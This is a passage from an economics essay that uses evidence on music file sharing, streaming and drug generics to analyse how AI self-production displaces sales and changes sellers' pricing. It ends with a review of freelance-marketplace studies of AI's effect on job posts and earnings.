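Zentner also used instruments, namely the speed of people's internet connections and how skilled they were at using the internet. With these instruments, the relationship between downloading and buying changed from positive to negative. Zentner estimated that file sharing reduced the probability of buying music by 30 percent, and that sales in 2002 would have been about 7.8 percent higher without it. His survey didn't record how many songs people downloaded or how many albums they bought, so it can't be used to calculate a displacement rate. And if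 some people paid for faster connections because they liked music, using connection speed as an instrument has the same problem as the original comparison.

*Testing file sharing's impact on music album sales in cities* (Liebowitz, 2008) compared album sales in 99 American cities between 1998 and 2003. Liebowitz had no record of downloads, so he used the share of people with internet access at home instead. The internet could also reduce album sales by giving people something else to do, so he tried to subtract this effect using data on television and radio, which lost 7 to 13 percent of their audience to the internet. He concluded that file sharing had caused the entire decline in album sales and that sales would otherwise have grown.

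That conclusion depends on whether television and radio are the right comparison. Someone who starts playing games online might give up albums more readily than television. But the city study would detect people who slowly stopped buying music altogether, which a week-by-week comparison of albums could miss.

### Why the estimates disagreed

Most later research found that piracy reduced sales. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *The Truth About Piracy*, 22 of 25 peer-reviewed papers, some of them about film and television, found that piracy lowered revenue from legal sales. *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Danaher, Smith and Telang, also found that the vast majority of studies reported harm. By 2016 Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf agreed that most studies showed that piracy displaced some sales, and the remaining disagreement was about how many.

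Some of it came from confusing three different measures. Liebowitz (2014), in *How much of the decline in sound recording sales*, distinguishes the displacement rate from the percentage of sales lost and from the percentage of the decline that file sharing caused:

percentage of sales lost = displacement rate × downloads ÷ sales

percentage of the decline = displacement rate × downloads ÷ fall in sales

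Suppose yearly album sales fall from 100 to 75 while people download 100 albums at a displacement rate of 0.2. File sharing has then displaced 20 sales, which is 20 percent of the original sales and 80 percent of the decline. If people had downloaded 200 albums at the same rate, the loss would have been 40 sales, and for sales to still fall by only 25, some other source would have had to add 15.

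Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf wrote in 2016 that a typical study puts the displacement rate at about 20 percent, and inferred that other changes in the industry must have had a significant influence. That doesn't follow, because at a rate of 20 percent file sharing could have caused all of the decline in sales or very little of it, depending on how much people downloaded.

For 12 studies that had found harm, Liebowitz calculated the percentage of the decline in sales that each attributed to file sharing. Seven attributed all of it, and an eighth, by Rob and Waldfogel, gave either 35 percent or more than 100, depending on which of their estimates he used. Zentner's European study gave nearly 200 percent, because he had estimated a loss of more than 7 percent when sales had fallen by about 4. These figures are less reliable than they look, since Liebowitz ignored the margins of error and left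 out studies that found no harm. Still, they make it difficult to argue that most researchers thought file sharing was a minor cause.

Two studies using later data gave somewhat lower figures. Waldfogel (2010), in *Music file sharing and sales displacement in the iTunes era*, asked about 500 students which of 50 popular songs they had and how they got them. By Liebowitz's account, each downloaded song displaced about 0.27 purchases, which would explain roughly two-thirds of the decline in sales by 2009. Zentner (2009), in *Ten years of file sharing*, used sales from 49 countries between 1997 and 2008 and attributed 58 to 92 percent of the decline to file sharing.

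The results also depended on whether researchers followed albums or people. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf point out that studies of downloads of particular albums tend to find little displacement, while surveys of people find much more. They distrust the surveys because the mix of people in them may change in ways the researchers can't see. For example, if the first households online were keen record buyers and later ones weren't, average spending among internet users would fall even if nobody downloaded anything. In a 2013 study by the economist Hong, allowing for such changes reduced the estimated share of the decline caused by file sharing from 100 percent to 20 percent, although Liebowitz argues that the same results better support 40 percent.

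Another possible explanation is that downloading one album replaces buying a different one. Someone who gets three free albums in October may not buy a fourth in November. A study of album-by-album sales could miss this loss, but a survey of everything each person bought would include it.

### Other mistakes in counting lost sales

Sales can fall for reasons other than copying. Between 1999 and 2003, American spending on films on DVD and video rose by more than $5 billion, while spending on albums fell by $2.6 billion. Record sales had also been unusually high in the 1990s, as people replaced their old records and cassettes with CDs. Researchers can check for other causes by looking at people who can't copy. Households without a computer cut their spending on CDs by 43 percent between 1999 and 2004, according to figures that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf took from a government survey. This suggests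 that file sharing wasn't the only cause, but these households may have differed from others in age and income, and some could have got copied CDs from friends.

Free copies can also lead to purchases, as when someone downloads two songs and then buys the album. Defenders of file sharing often assumed that this sampling would raise total sales, but Liebowitz argued in 2005 that it might lower them, because people who can try albums first will choose ones they like better and may then be satisfied with fewer. A researcher measuring the effect of sampling has to count the purchases it prevents as well as the ones it prompts. Pathak's logo is a similar case with AI, because the generated version didn't entirely replace the designer.

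A very small displacement rate can add up to a large loss. Suppose people generate 10,000 images in a market where photographers used to sell 1,000, and each generated image displaces 0.02 sales on average. Photographers then lose 200 sales, a fifth of their business. But if a study estimates the rate as 0.02 with a margin of error of 0.05, the result is consistent with anything from a gain of 300 sales to a loss of 700. The estimate would not be statistically significant, and a careless reader might take that to mean there was no effect.

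The number of items can be as uncertain as the rate. Liebowitz (2005), in *File-Sharing*, mentions a research firm that put the number of audio files downloaded in the United States in 2003 at 12 billion in one statement and 60 billion in another.

### Applying these methods to AI

Researchers can do a study like the German one only if they know which album each download might replace, but a generated track doesn't replace any particular album. If each pianist loses a tiny fraction of her sales because cafés generate their own music, researchers who compare one album with another may find no effect even though sales are falling across the whole category.

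It therefore makes more sense to follow buyers, and to record everything they might have bought instead. For a generated poster, that includes a designer's commission, a stock photograph and a ready-made template. Suppose business owners generate 1,000 posters. Without AI, 50 of them would have hired a designer for $500, 150 would have bought a $10 template, and the rest would have drawn something by hand or gone without. The displacement rate is 0.2, and sellers lose

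50 × $500 + 150 × $10 = $26,500.

Designers lose $25,000 of that and template sellers only $1,500, although template sellers lose three times as many sales. Lost revenue was simpler to estimate for file sharing, because albums all cost roughly the same.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one item. Someone may generate 20 images before she gets a poster she can use. If there is a 0.2 chance that she would otherwise have bought a poster, the rate of lost sales is 0.2 per finished poster, or 0.01 per image. Researchers can use either rate if they multiply it by the matching count, but multiplying 0.2 by the number of images would overstate the loss by a factor of 20.

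A good instrument would make AI easier to use for some buyers and not others, for reasons unrelated to what they need. For example, a business association might give its members free subscriptions to an image model in random order, and a researcher could compare what they spent on design before and after. An outage at an AI company would be less useful. A shop owner who can't generate a poster during the outage may wait a day rather than hire a designer, even if AI is the reason she stopped hiring designers. A study that relied on outages could miss gradual changes in buying habits, as Rob and Waldfogel feared the German study had.

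Asking people directly is cheaper. Rob and Waldfogel's experience suggests asking what a buyer would have paid when she needed the item, not what it is worth to her now. Without that question, Gouniyal's posters would look like a large lost sale. Researchers would still need to check her answer against her past spending, because people sometimes misjudge what they would have done.

None of the self-production studies in the previous section provides a displacement rate. The McKinsey survey comes closest because it asked about skipped software purchases, but it didn't count the tools the organisations had built. A fall in freelance jobs doesn't provide a rate either, unless someone also counts what clients generated for themselves.

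Analysts should not borrow the figure of 0.2 from music. The students in that survey were downloading albums when many stereos couldn't play the files, and Liebowitz notes that downloads became better substitutes for CDs as portable players spread. The rate for generated items could be higher, because they can fit a buyer's needs more closely than anything on sale, or lower, because they are so cheap that people make them for purposes they would never have spent money on. For now, an analyst should try a wide range of rates. If 1,000 people each generate an illustration of a kind that sells for $50, the loss is $2,500 at a rate of 0.05 and $25,000 at a rate of 0.5.

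## Predicting how sellers change prices and packages

The estimates so far hold the price of an illustration at $50 no matter how many buyers start making their own. A seller losing customers would probably try a different price or a different way of charging, and her income would depend on that choice as well as on the number of sales she loses.

### The best price in the running example

Suppose a single seller serves the same 1,000 buyers, each of whom values the bought illustration at $100. Another copy costs her nothing, so she wants the price that brings in the most money. If nobody can generate an illustration, that price is $100 and her income is $100,000.

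Now let them generate the $80 version at full costs from $0 to $80, so that reservation prices again range from $20 to $100. At a price P between those two figures, she sells

1,000 × (100 − P)/80 = 12.5 × (100 − P)

illustrations and takes in 12.5 × P × (100 − P). Since P and 100 − P always add up to 100, their product is largest when they are equal, which happens at a price of $50. She makes 625 sales and earns $31,250.

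If everyone's full cost halves, reservation prices range from $20 to $60, and she sells 25 × (60 − P). Her best price is then $30, which gives her 750 sales and $22,500. If she stayed at $50, she would make only 250 sales and $12,500. If everyone's full cost falls to zero, every buyer will pay at most $20 for the better version, so she charges $20, sells to all 1,000 and earns $20,000.

| Full cost of generating | Best price | Sales | Buyers who generate | Income |
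|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can generate | $100 | 1,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
| $0 to $80 | $50 | 625 | 375 | $31,250 |
| $0 to $40 | $30 | 750 | 250 | $22,500 |
| $0 | $20 | 1,000 | 0 | $20,000 |

Down the table, sales fall and then recover, while income keeps falling. In the last row, the seller has lost 80 percent of her income because buyers can generate the product, even though none of them do. An analyst who counted only lost sales would miss this loss, because sales have fully recovered.

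Her income eventually falls to $20,000, or $20 from each of 1,000 buyers, which is the value of what they can't make themselves. It reaches that level before generating becomes free, because once nobody's full cost is above $20, she earns the most by charging $20 and keeping every buyer. Easier tools don't reduce her income after that, but it would still fall if the generated pictures improved. If the generated version were worth $90 instead of $80, her income would fall to $10,000.

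This seller has no rivals. If other illustrators offered equally good work, competition could push the price below $20, since another copy costs them nothing either.

### When the price rises instead

The buyers in this example differ only in how much trouble it takes them to generate an illustration, but some real buyers won't consider a generated version at all. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 buyers are companies whose lawyers forbid generated images, and they would pay up to $150. The other 800 would pay up to $100. Before AI, the seller charges $100 and earns $100,000, because selling only to the 200 companies at $150 would bring in just $30,000.

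Once the other 800 buyers can generate for free a version worth $80 to them, they will pay at most $20 for the seller's. She could charge everyone $20 and earn $20,000, but she earns $30,000 if she charges $150 and sells only to the remaining 200. Her price rises from $100 to $150 while her income falls from $100,000 to $30,000, so someone who looked only at prices would wrongly conclude that AI had helped her.

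Something like this happened to branded drugs in the 1980s. *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals* (Frank and Salkever, 1997) studied 32 drugs that lost their patents in the early to mid-1980s. After cheap generic versions arrived, the brands' prices rose, while generic prices fell sharply. The usual explanation is that patients and doctors who cared about price switched to generics, and the manufacturer then set its price for those loyal to the brand.

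The pattern didn't last. Saha and Xu (2021), in *The ‘Generic Competition Paradox’ Revisited*, followed 78 drugs between 2009 and 2020. Relative to drug prices in general, brand prices rose 6.0 percent a year before generics arrived and fell 1.3 percent a year afterwards. These are list prices, which exclude the discounts manufacturers negotiate with insurers, so the prices insurers paid may have moved differently.

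Saha and Xu attribute the change to pressure from the organisations that pay for drugs. Insurers now charge patients less for generics, and most American states require pharmacists to dispense one unless the doctor forbids it. Loyal patients therefore have less say than before. The same could happen to an illustrator's loyal customers if, for example, their employers told them to try an image model before hiring anyone.

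Drug companies can also sell to both groups. Of the 78 drugs, 45 had an authorized generic, a cheap version that lets the brand's owner keep part of the generic market. Brand prices held up better for these drugs. An illustrator could sell AI-made icons cheaply under another name and keep charging high prices for her hand-drawn work, although buyers might then question the higher price.

Average spending per customer can rise without any change in prices if the customers who spend the least leave. If a designer has nine customers who spend $50 each and one who spends $1,000, her average is $145. If the nine leave, it becomes $1,000. The freelance marketplace Fiverr has had fewer buyers and higher average spending per buyer, which could be due to higher prices or to the loss of buyers who spent little.

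### Charging for copies through the price of the original

Sellers can sometimes earn money from copying without preventing it. If everyone who buys a CD also makes a cassette of it for the car, and the cassette is worth $3 to them, they will pay up to $3 more for the CD. Economists call this indirect appropriability.

The best-known evidence for indirect appropriability, where sellers charge more for originals that buyers will copy, concerns photocopiers. A journal subscription is worth more to a library if its readers can take copies of the articles home. *Copying and Indirect Appropriability* (Liebowitz, 1985) compared the prices that 80 economics journals charged libraries and individuals in 1959 and 1982. It found that publishers could charge libraries more for journals that readers used heavily, and concluded that photocopying hadn't harmed publishers. *The Impact of Reprography on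 the Copyright System* (Liebowitz, 1981), an earlier report for the Canadian government, gives clearer details. Among 54 leading journals from outside Canada, the average library subscription cost 26 percent more than an individual one in 1970 and 66 percent more in 1978.

Publishers might have raised library prices anyway, once they learned that libraries would pay. One result in the 1981 report also fits the theory badly. Liebowitz expected more journals to start charging libraries and individuals different prices as photocopying spread, but in a survey he cites, the share that did so rose only from 35 percent in 1969 to 36 percent in 1973.

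By 2005, Liebowitz thought other economists had taken his idea much too far. *Economists’ Topsy-Turvy View of Piracy* (Liebowitz 2005) sets out two conditions for a seller to recover the value of copies by charging more for the original. First, the person who buys the original has to benefit from the copy, as she does when she makes it for herself. Second, buyers must make roughly the same number of copies each, unless the seller can charge the heavy copiers more. Suppose one CD buyer in ten makes cassettes worth $30 to her and the others make none. If the record company raises the price by $30, it loses the other nine. Publishers didn't have this problem with libraries, which were easy to identify and charge separately. File sharing doesn't meet the first condition, because people who let strangers download their music get nothing in return and so won't pay more for the CD.

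Self-production doesn't meet this condition either. A café owner who generates her own piano music doesn't buy a recording, so no musician can add the value of the generated music to a recording's price. The company that trains the music model is more like a library, because it needs recordings and can pay for them out of its users' fees.

Some record companies have begun to charge for this. In September 2026 the song generator Suno released new models that it had developed with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. Suno also agreed to retire its older models. If its payments rise with use, the owners of those catalogues can recover some of what they lose to generated music. A pianist whose recordings aren't in any of the catalogues recovers nothing, even if the café would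 otherwise have licensed one of her tracks. (A developer with royalties to pay may also charge its users more, which would raise the full cost of generating.)

### Why people paid for streaming when copies were free

Record companies eventually responded to piracy by changing what they sold. Listeners can now play almost anything on a streaming service by paying a monthly fee or listening to advertisements, rather than buying each album or song.

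Revenue has more than doubled since then. According to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*, recorded music earned $14 billion worldwide in 2014, when CDs were still its main source of income and Spotify had 15 million paying subscribers. By 2024 Spotify had 263 million, and 69 percent of the industry's $29.6 billion came from streaming. Revenue rose another 6.4 percent in 2025, to $31.7 billion, the eleventh straight year of growth, according to IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026*. IFPI is the record companies' trade body, and its figures aren't adjusted for inflation.

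Paid subscriptions brought in 52.4 percent of the industry's 2025 revenue, from 837 million users, or about $20 per user for the year. The industry now collects a little money from each of many people, some of whom would once have paid nothing.

*Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015) uses a simple model to explain why someone might pay a fee for songs she could get free. In the model, pirating a song takes no money but has drawbacks for the listener, such as the trouble of finding it or a feeling of guilt.

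Suppose that in one month a listener comes across 35 songs she likes. Five are worth $2 each to her, ten are worth 60 cents and twenty are worth 20 cents. A download costs $1, and pirating a song is 50 cents' worth of trouble. If she pays for downloads, she buys the five best songs and comes out $5 ahead. If she pirates, she takes the best fifteen and comes out ahead by

5 × $1.50 + 10 × $0.10 = $8.50.

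A streaming service that charges $10 a month gives her all 35 songs, which are worth $20 to her, so she comes out $10 ahead. She subscribes even though the pirated songs were free, because the service saves her the trouble of pirating and gives her the 20 songs that weren't worth that trouble.

A flat fee also evens out differences in taste. If one person values a jazz album at $8 and a metal album at $2, and another person values them the other way round, a shop that charges $8 an album sells one to each and takes in $16. If it sold the two albums together for $10, both people would buy the pair and it would take in $20.

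Piracy still limits the fee, because the listener in the example would go back to pirating if the service charged more than $11.50. Someone who finds pirating no trouble won't subscribe at any price. Someone who used to buy twenty downloads a month now pays $10 instead of $20, so record companies lose money on their best customers. Whether streaming raises record companies' total revenue depends on how many listeners of each kind there are.

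### How many streams it took to lose a sale

Aguiar and Waldfogel tried to measure the total effect with data from 2013 to 2015, when Spotify was growing quickly. Spotify published weekly play counts for only the 50 most popular songs in each country, so they multiplied those counts by 11.2 to estimate total streams.

Across individual songs, every 14 additional streams went with one additional sale. This doesn't show that streaming increases sales, because people both stream and buy hits. The paper therefore looked at whether total US track sales were lower in weeks with more streaming, after allowing for the time of year. On this measure, every 137 streams displaced one sale. A separate comparison across countries suggested that 47 streams prevented one pirated download.

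Record companies and other rights holders received about $0.82 for each track sold and $0.007 for each stream. For every 137 streams, they therefore gained

137 × $0.007 = $0.96

and lost $0.82. Aguiar and Waldfogel concluded that streaming had left revenue roughly unchanged.

That conclusion depends heavily on the data used. In a comparison of 21 countries during 2013, every 43 streams displaced one sale, which would mean gaining $0.30 from streaming for every $0.82 lost in sales. The loss disappeared when the United States was excluded. The US figure of 137 streams per lost sale comes from a longer period with more growth in streaming, but it follows a single country over time. If Americans were buying fewer downloads for another reason, such as watching more music videos on YouTube, the estimate would wrongly include that decline in Spotify's effect. The revenue calculation also leaves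 out albums.

The published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018), considers several streaming services together. Their average pay was much lower, at about $2.14 per thousand streams, so it takes about 383 streams to make up for one lost sale. Even so, the effect on revenue was again close to zero. *Displacement and complementarity in the recorded music industry* (Ivaldi, Nicolle and colleagues), a later study of more than 300,000 products in France, also found that streaming displaced sales of individual tracks.

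These estimates don't explain why revenue doubled, because they cover a period when people still bought many downloads. As those sales shrank, new subscribers had fewer purchases to give up, so more of each fee was a gain for the industry. Sellers in other markets who switch to subscriptions might also see little benefit for the first few years.

### How a streaming service divides the money

An additional stream doesn't always bring in more money, because a subscriber pays the same monthly fee however many songs they play. Many services use a pro-rata system, which pools the money for rights holders and divides it by each one's share of all streams.

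Suppose a streaming service has two subscribers and puts $7 of each one's monthly fee into a pool for musicians. In a month, a student plays a pop band 90 times, and a nurse plays a pianist 10 times. The pool is $14 and there are 100 streams, so each stream earns 14 cents. The band gets $12.60 and the pianist gets $1.40, even though the nurse played only the pianist and contributed $7.

The table shows what happens if the student starts listening to AI music. In the second and third rows, she plays tracks that someone else generated and uploaded to the service. In the fourth, she listens outside the service to songs she generated herself.

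| What the student does | Pool | Band | Pianist | Uploader of AI tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the band 90 times | $14 | $12.60 | $1.40 | $0 |
| Replaces 40 of those plays with AI tracks | $14 | $7.00 | $1.40 | $5.60 |
| Adds 40 plays of AI tracks | $14 | $9.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Replaces 40 plays with her own songs elsewhere | $14 | $11.67 | $2.33 | $0 |
| Cancels her subscription | $7 | $0 | $7.00 | $0 |

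When the student adds AI tracks to her listening, the pianist loses money even though the nurse's habits haven't changed. This is market dilution, and it happens without anyone giving up a human-made song. When the student listens to her own songs elsewhere, the band gets less and the pianist gets more, but human musicians as a group lose nothing because she still pays her fee. As a group, they lose money only when an uploader takes a share of the pool or the student cancels. The pianist's gain in the last row is large because the service has only one subscriber left, and it would be tiny on a real service.

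### AI music on streaming services

Most of the evidence about AI music on streaming services concerns cheaper selling, in which somebody generates a track and uploads it. The French service Deezer, which uses software to detect these tracks, was receiving 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44 percent of all uploads (Belfiore 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). By June the share had passed half, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. Deezer's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel 2026), reports nearly 90,000 a day and more than half of uploads on peak days, so the usual share may be a little lower.

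People rarely listen to fully AI-generated tracks. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85 percent are still fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all Deezer streams.

The pro-rata system makes the fraud profitable. Suppose a fraudster opens a third account on the two-subscriber service, pays the $10 fee and has a computer play his own track 900 times. The pool grows to $21 and the number of streams to 1,000. He collects $18.90, the band's income falls from $12.60 to $1.89, and the pianist gets 21 cents. People could do this before AI, but they needed tracks to play, and AI supplies those almost for free.

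Deezer says it withholds royalties from streams it identifies as fraudulent. It also plans to delete AI tracks that it has linked to fraud or that nobody has played for six months. Tidal is stricter and pays nothing for AI-generated songs, while Bandcamp bans them.

The listening figures are low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. A service that recommended them might have a much higher share. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its detection software. Its figures leave out AI tracks that the software misses and songs that people made partly with AI.

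In a 2025 survey by Ipsos for Deezer, 97 percent of people couldn't tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one, so listeners don't seem to be avoiding AI music because they can hear the difference. In the 2026 edition (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*), 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. The survey also found that 41 percent would like to filter it out. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track. These are different groups of people, and one track in a playlist may account for very little listening. Still, the figures suggest that people will listen to AI music when a service presents it to them, whatever they say about it.

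So far, AI tracks make up a far larger share of the catalogue than of listening. To estimate what musicians have lost, an analyst should start from AI tracks' share of royalties. Their share of uploads is much less useful, because a track that nobody plays takes no money from the royalty pool.

### Songs people generate for themselves

Much less is known about people who generate songs for their own listening. *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investors valued Suno, a song generator, at $5.4 billion in June 2026, more than twice its value six months earlier. But the valuation doesn't show how often people play the songs they make, or what they would otherwise have listened to. Some users may enjoy making a song and never play it again. Others may upload their songs hoping to earn royalties, which would make them sellers.

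It would be useful to know how many hours people spend listening to songs they generated themselves, and how many of these people cancel a streaming subscription, but neither figure appears to be public.

The earlier streaming example shows why the two could be very different. The listener's 35 songs were worth $20 a month to her, and the service charged $10. Suppose she no longer considers pirating and can replace $6 of that value with songs she generates. The subscription still gives her $14 worth of music that she can't make, so she keeps it, even if she spends a third of her listening time on her own songs. She cancels only when her own songs replace more than $10 of the value.

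A subscription therefore protects musicians' total income from partial replacement better than selling songs one at a time does. If she were buying downloads, she might drop one purchase after another. But the protection could end suddenly if many subscribers are in a similar position. Their listening might shift for years with little effect on revenue, and then a modest improvement in song generators could lead many of them to cancel. The service would also find it harder to raise its fee in the meantime, because the most she would pay has already fallen from $20 to $14.

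IFPI's figures show no sign of widespread cancellation through the end of 2025, a year in which revenue from paid subscriptions grew 8.8 percent. But new subscribers in one country can offset cancellations in another, and the total doesn't show how many more people would have subscribed without AI. The figures also predate the 2026 versions of the song generators.

Streaming's success against piracy may be a poor guide to how it will do against AI. Pirates offered the same songs as streaming services, so a service could win by being easier to use. Song generators are also getting easier to use, and a user with a monthly plan may pay nothing extra for another song. Streaming services can still offer music that subscribers can't make themselves. That may be nearly everything a fan of a particular singer listens to, but a café owner who only wants three hours of quiet piano may be able to generate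 all of it.

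## Reading the evidence from freelance markets

Much of the early evidence on how AI affects sellers comes from Upwork and Fiverr, websites where clients hire freelancers to work remotely. Someone who needs product descriptions for an online shop can post the job there. If she asks ChatGPT to write them instead, she doesn't post the job. Researchers can't see what she did with ChatGPT, but they can count the posts, contracts and payments on these sites.

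### Why freelance sites show the effect early

A company that hires freelancers can respond to AI by posting fewer jobs next month, whereas an employer can't easily cut a salaried copywriter's pay by a third when AI takes over a third of her work. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied Upwork partly for this reason, since employers there often renegotiate and rehire. Freelance jobs also tend to have a clear end product, so a client can give ChatGPT much the same instructions she would have given a writer. Researchers can also see the job posts, which list the skills a client wants and often a budget.

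Freelance sites are a poor guide to the size of AI's effects elsewhere. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that demand for writing and translation had fallen by 20 to 50 percent on freelance sites. In Denmark's labour market, the effects of AI were smaller than 1 percent.

### Three changes that can look alike

Clients may do the work themselves, freelancers may work faster, and freelancers may move between fields. Suppose clients post 100 translation jobs a week at $100 each, and each job attracts 10 bids. The table shows what might happen if each of these changes took place alone.

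| What changes | Jobs posted | Bids per job | Price per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | $100 |
| 25 clients translate their own documents | 75 | 13.3 | $100 |
| Translators work faster, charge less and bid more | 120 | 15 | $60 |
| Some translators move to programming | 100 | 8 | $100 |

Only the second row describes self-production. A translator would find it harder to win a job in both the second and third rows, so her income alone wouldn't show which had happened. The number of job posts is more informative, though not conclusive. If a faster freelancer can do three jobs under one contract, a client may post less often without doing any of the work themselves.

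In practice these changes happen together, often to the same person. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who work with the same AI tools that clients can use instead of hiring them, and it calls their situation an "adoption bind".

### The first studies, with data up to 2023

Hui and colleagues followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who sold writing and editing with people in fields that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT came out, the writers and editors' monthly jobs fell by an estimated 2 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent. Designers and artists lost almost the same amounts after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared. Successful freelancers were no safer than others and may have lost more.

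The 2 percent probably understates the loss of jobs. The average freelancer started a job only once every two or three months, so many of the monthly figures are zero. The study handles these zeros with a formula similar to a logarithm, which shrinks changes between small numbers. If a freelancer used to get one job in 40 percent of months and now gets one in 36 percent, she has lost a tenth of her work, but the formula gives a fall of about 3.5 percent. An easier figure to interpret, from the same study, is that a writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth.

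These results reflect the combined effects of all three changes. A writer could have lost work to clients who wrote their own text or to rivals who used AI to write faster, and Hui and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of demand from those of supply.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counts job posts, which reflect clients' decisions more directly. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent compared with posts for jobs that need more manual work. Image generators led to a 17 percent fall in posts for image work. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the data covered 1.4 million posts between July 2021 and July 2023, and posts for writing alone fell by about 30 percent. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid more, which is consistent with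 clients doing the easy ones themselves. But the study has no data on what clients did instead of posting.

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating self-production. It sorts more than 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 clusters of similar skills. It labels 12 clusters substitutable, meaning that a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well without an expert's help as with it. In 59 complementary clusters, AI could at least halve an expert's time, but a non-expert's work would be much worse. The other 45 clusters, where AI could help only a little, serve as the comparison group.

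Compared with that group, posts fell by 25 percent in the substitutable clusters and showed no clear overall change in the complementary ones. This suggests that clients cut back where they could do the work themselves, but not simply because freelancers could work faster. The losses were concentrated in jobs expected to last up to three weeks. Changes varied widely within the groups. Posts for translation between western European languages fell by 23 percent, while posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. In the complementary clusters, posts seeking novices fell by about 15 percent.

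The researchers assigned the labels in 2024, when other studies had already reported falls in writing jobs. They tried to consider only what AI could do when ChatGPT came out, but what they had learned since may have influenced them.

Posts in the substitutable clusters fell by 7 percent. The estimated drop is 25 percent because posts elsewhere on the site grew, and difference-in-differences assumes that writing and translation would otherwise have grown too. That assumption fails if clients spend the money they save on other freelancers. Suppose a site has 100 writing posts and 100 video posts, and then ten clients generate their own text and hire video editors with the savings. There are now 90 writing posts and 110 video posts, so the estimated loss is 20 writing posts when the true loss is ten.

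*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also looked at what freelancers did, using records of job posts, bids and payments on a large site from September 2021 to August 2023. In the fields closest to what language models can do, posts fell by about 22 percent and bids by about 17 percent. Some freelancers stopped bidding, but not enough to match the drop in posts, and the average job attracted about 14 percent more bids.

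Some of the others moved into programming, where jobs paid about 40 percent more on average. Posts for exposed programming jobs fell about as much as posts for other exposed work, but bids fell much less. Programmers who were winning fewer jobs may therefore have lost some of them to former writers. Freelancers with top ratings increased the share of programming in their bids by about 19 percent, and others by about 5 percent. Freelancers who kept relying on exposed fields and did not move into programming lost about 21 percent of their monthly income, while those who moved had no measurable loss. The movers were more skilled to begin with, so a less skilled writer who made the same move might not do as well.

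The first studies disagree about images. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect of image generators on image jobs, in contrast to the 17 percent fall in *Who Is AI Replacing?*

### Companies that moved their spending to AI

Job posts don't show whether a particular client replaced freelancers with AI, so *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used payment records from thousands of companies. The share of these companies' spending that went to Upwork, Fiverr and five similar marketplaces fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the companies that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

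Some of this decline would have happened without AI, because the study included only companies that had used a marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Some of them probably had a temporary need for freelancers that had ended by spring 2025.

Stevens therefore compared companies that had relied heavily on freelance marketplaces with those that had used them less. The heaviest users spent an additional $0.03 on AI for each dollar they cut from marketplace spending, while the next group spent an additional $0.30. Stevens concludes that AI is much cheaper than the freelancers it replaces.

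However, the heaviest users spent less on marketplaces in the first half of 2022 than in late 2021, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. Companies that had just had an unusually busy quarter for freelance work also had the most room to cut back. If a company cut its freelance spending by $100 and spent $3 more on AI, but only $10 of the cut was due to AI, the true ratio would be $0.30 of AI spending per dollar cut, not $0.03.

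The ratio also counts only fees. Stevens acknowledges that the records don't show all the costs of bringing AI in-house, such as computing infrastructure and additional engineers. They also leave out the time employees spend prompting AI and checking its output, and payments for AI from Google, Microsoft or Meta. A company that met a freelancer on Upwork and later paid her directly would also look in the records as if it had stopped hiring her. Stevens works for Ramp, which supplied the data and whose business is helping companies manage their spending.

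Across all the companies, AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell. Most of the new AI spending probably had little to do with freelancers.

### Price matters more and credentials matter less

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026, a period in which they completed 2.26 million contracts. Each field got a score for the share of its tasks that a language model could do in half the time or less. After ChatGPT came out, contracts in the most exposed field fell by an estimated 7.0 percent relative to a field with no exposure. In the last four quarters, the fall was 9.6 percent. (These figures come from a formula that shrinks changes between small numbers, like the one Hui and colleagues used.)

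The study mainly examines how clients choose among freelancers. For each quarter, the researchers predicted how many contracts a freelancer would win from her self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate, then calculated how much each contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed field, the combined contribution of the first three fell by 7.8 percent, while that of price rose by 1.1 percent. Because the contributions add up to predicted demand, some of the 7.8 percent fall reflects the loss of contracts, but that loss can't explain the rise for price. Work in exposed fields also shifted from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones, although this is clear only in the last four quarters.

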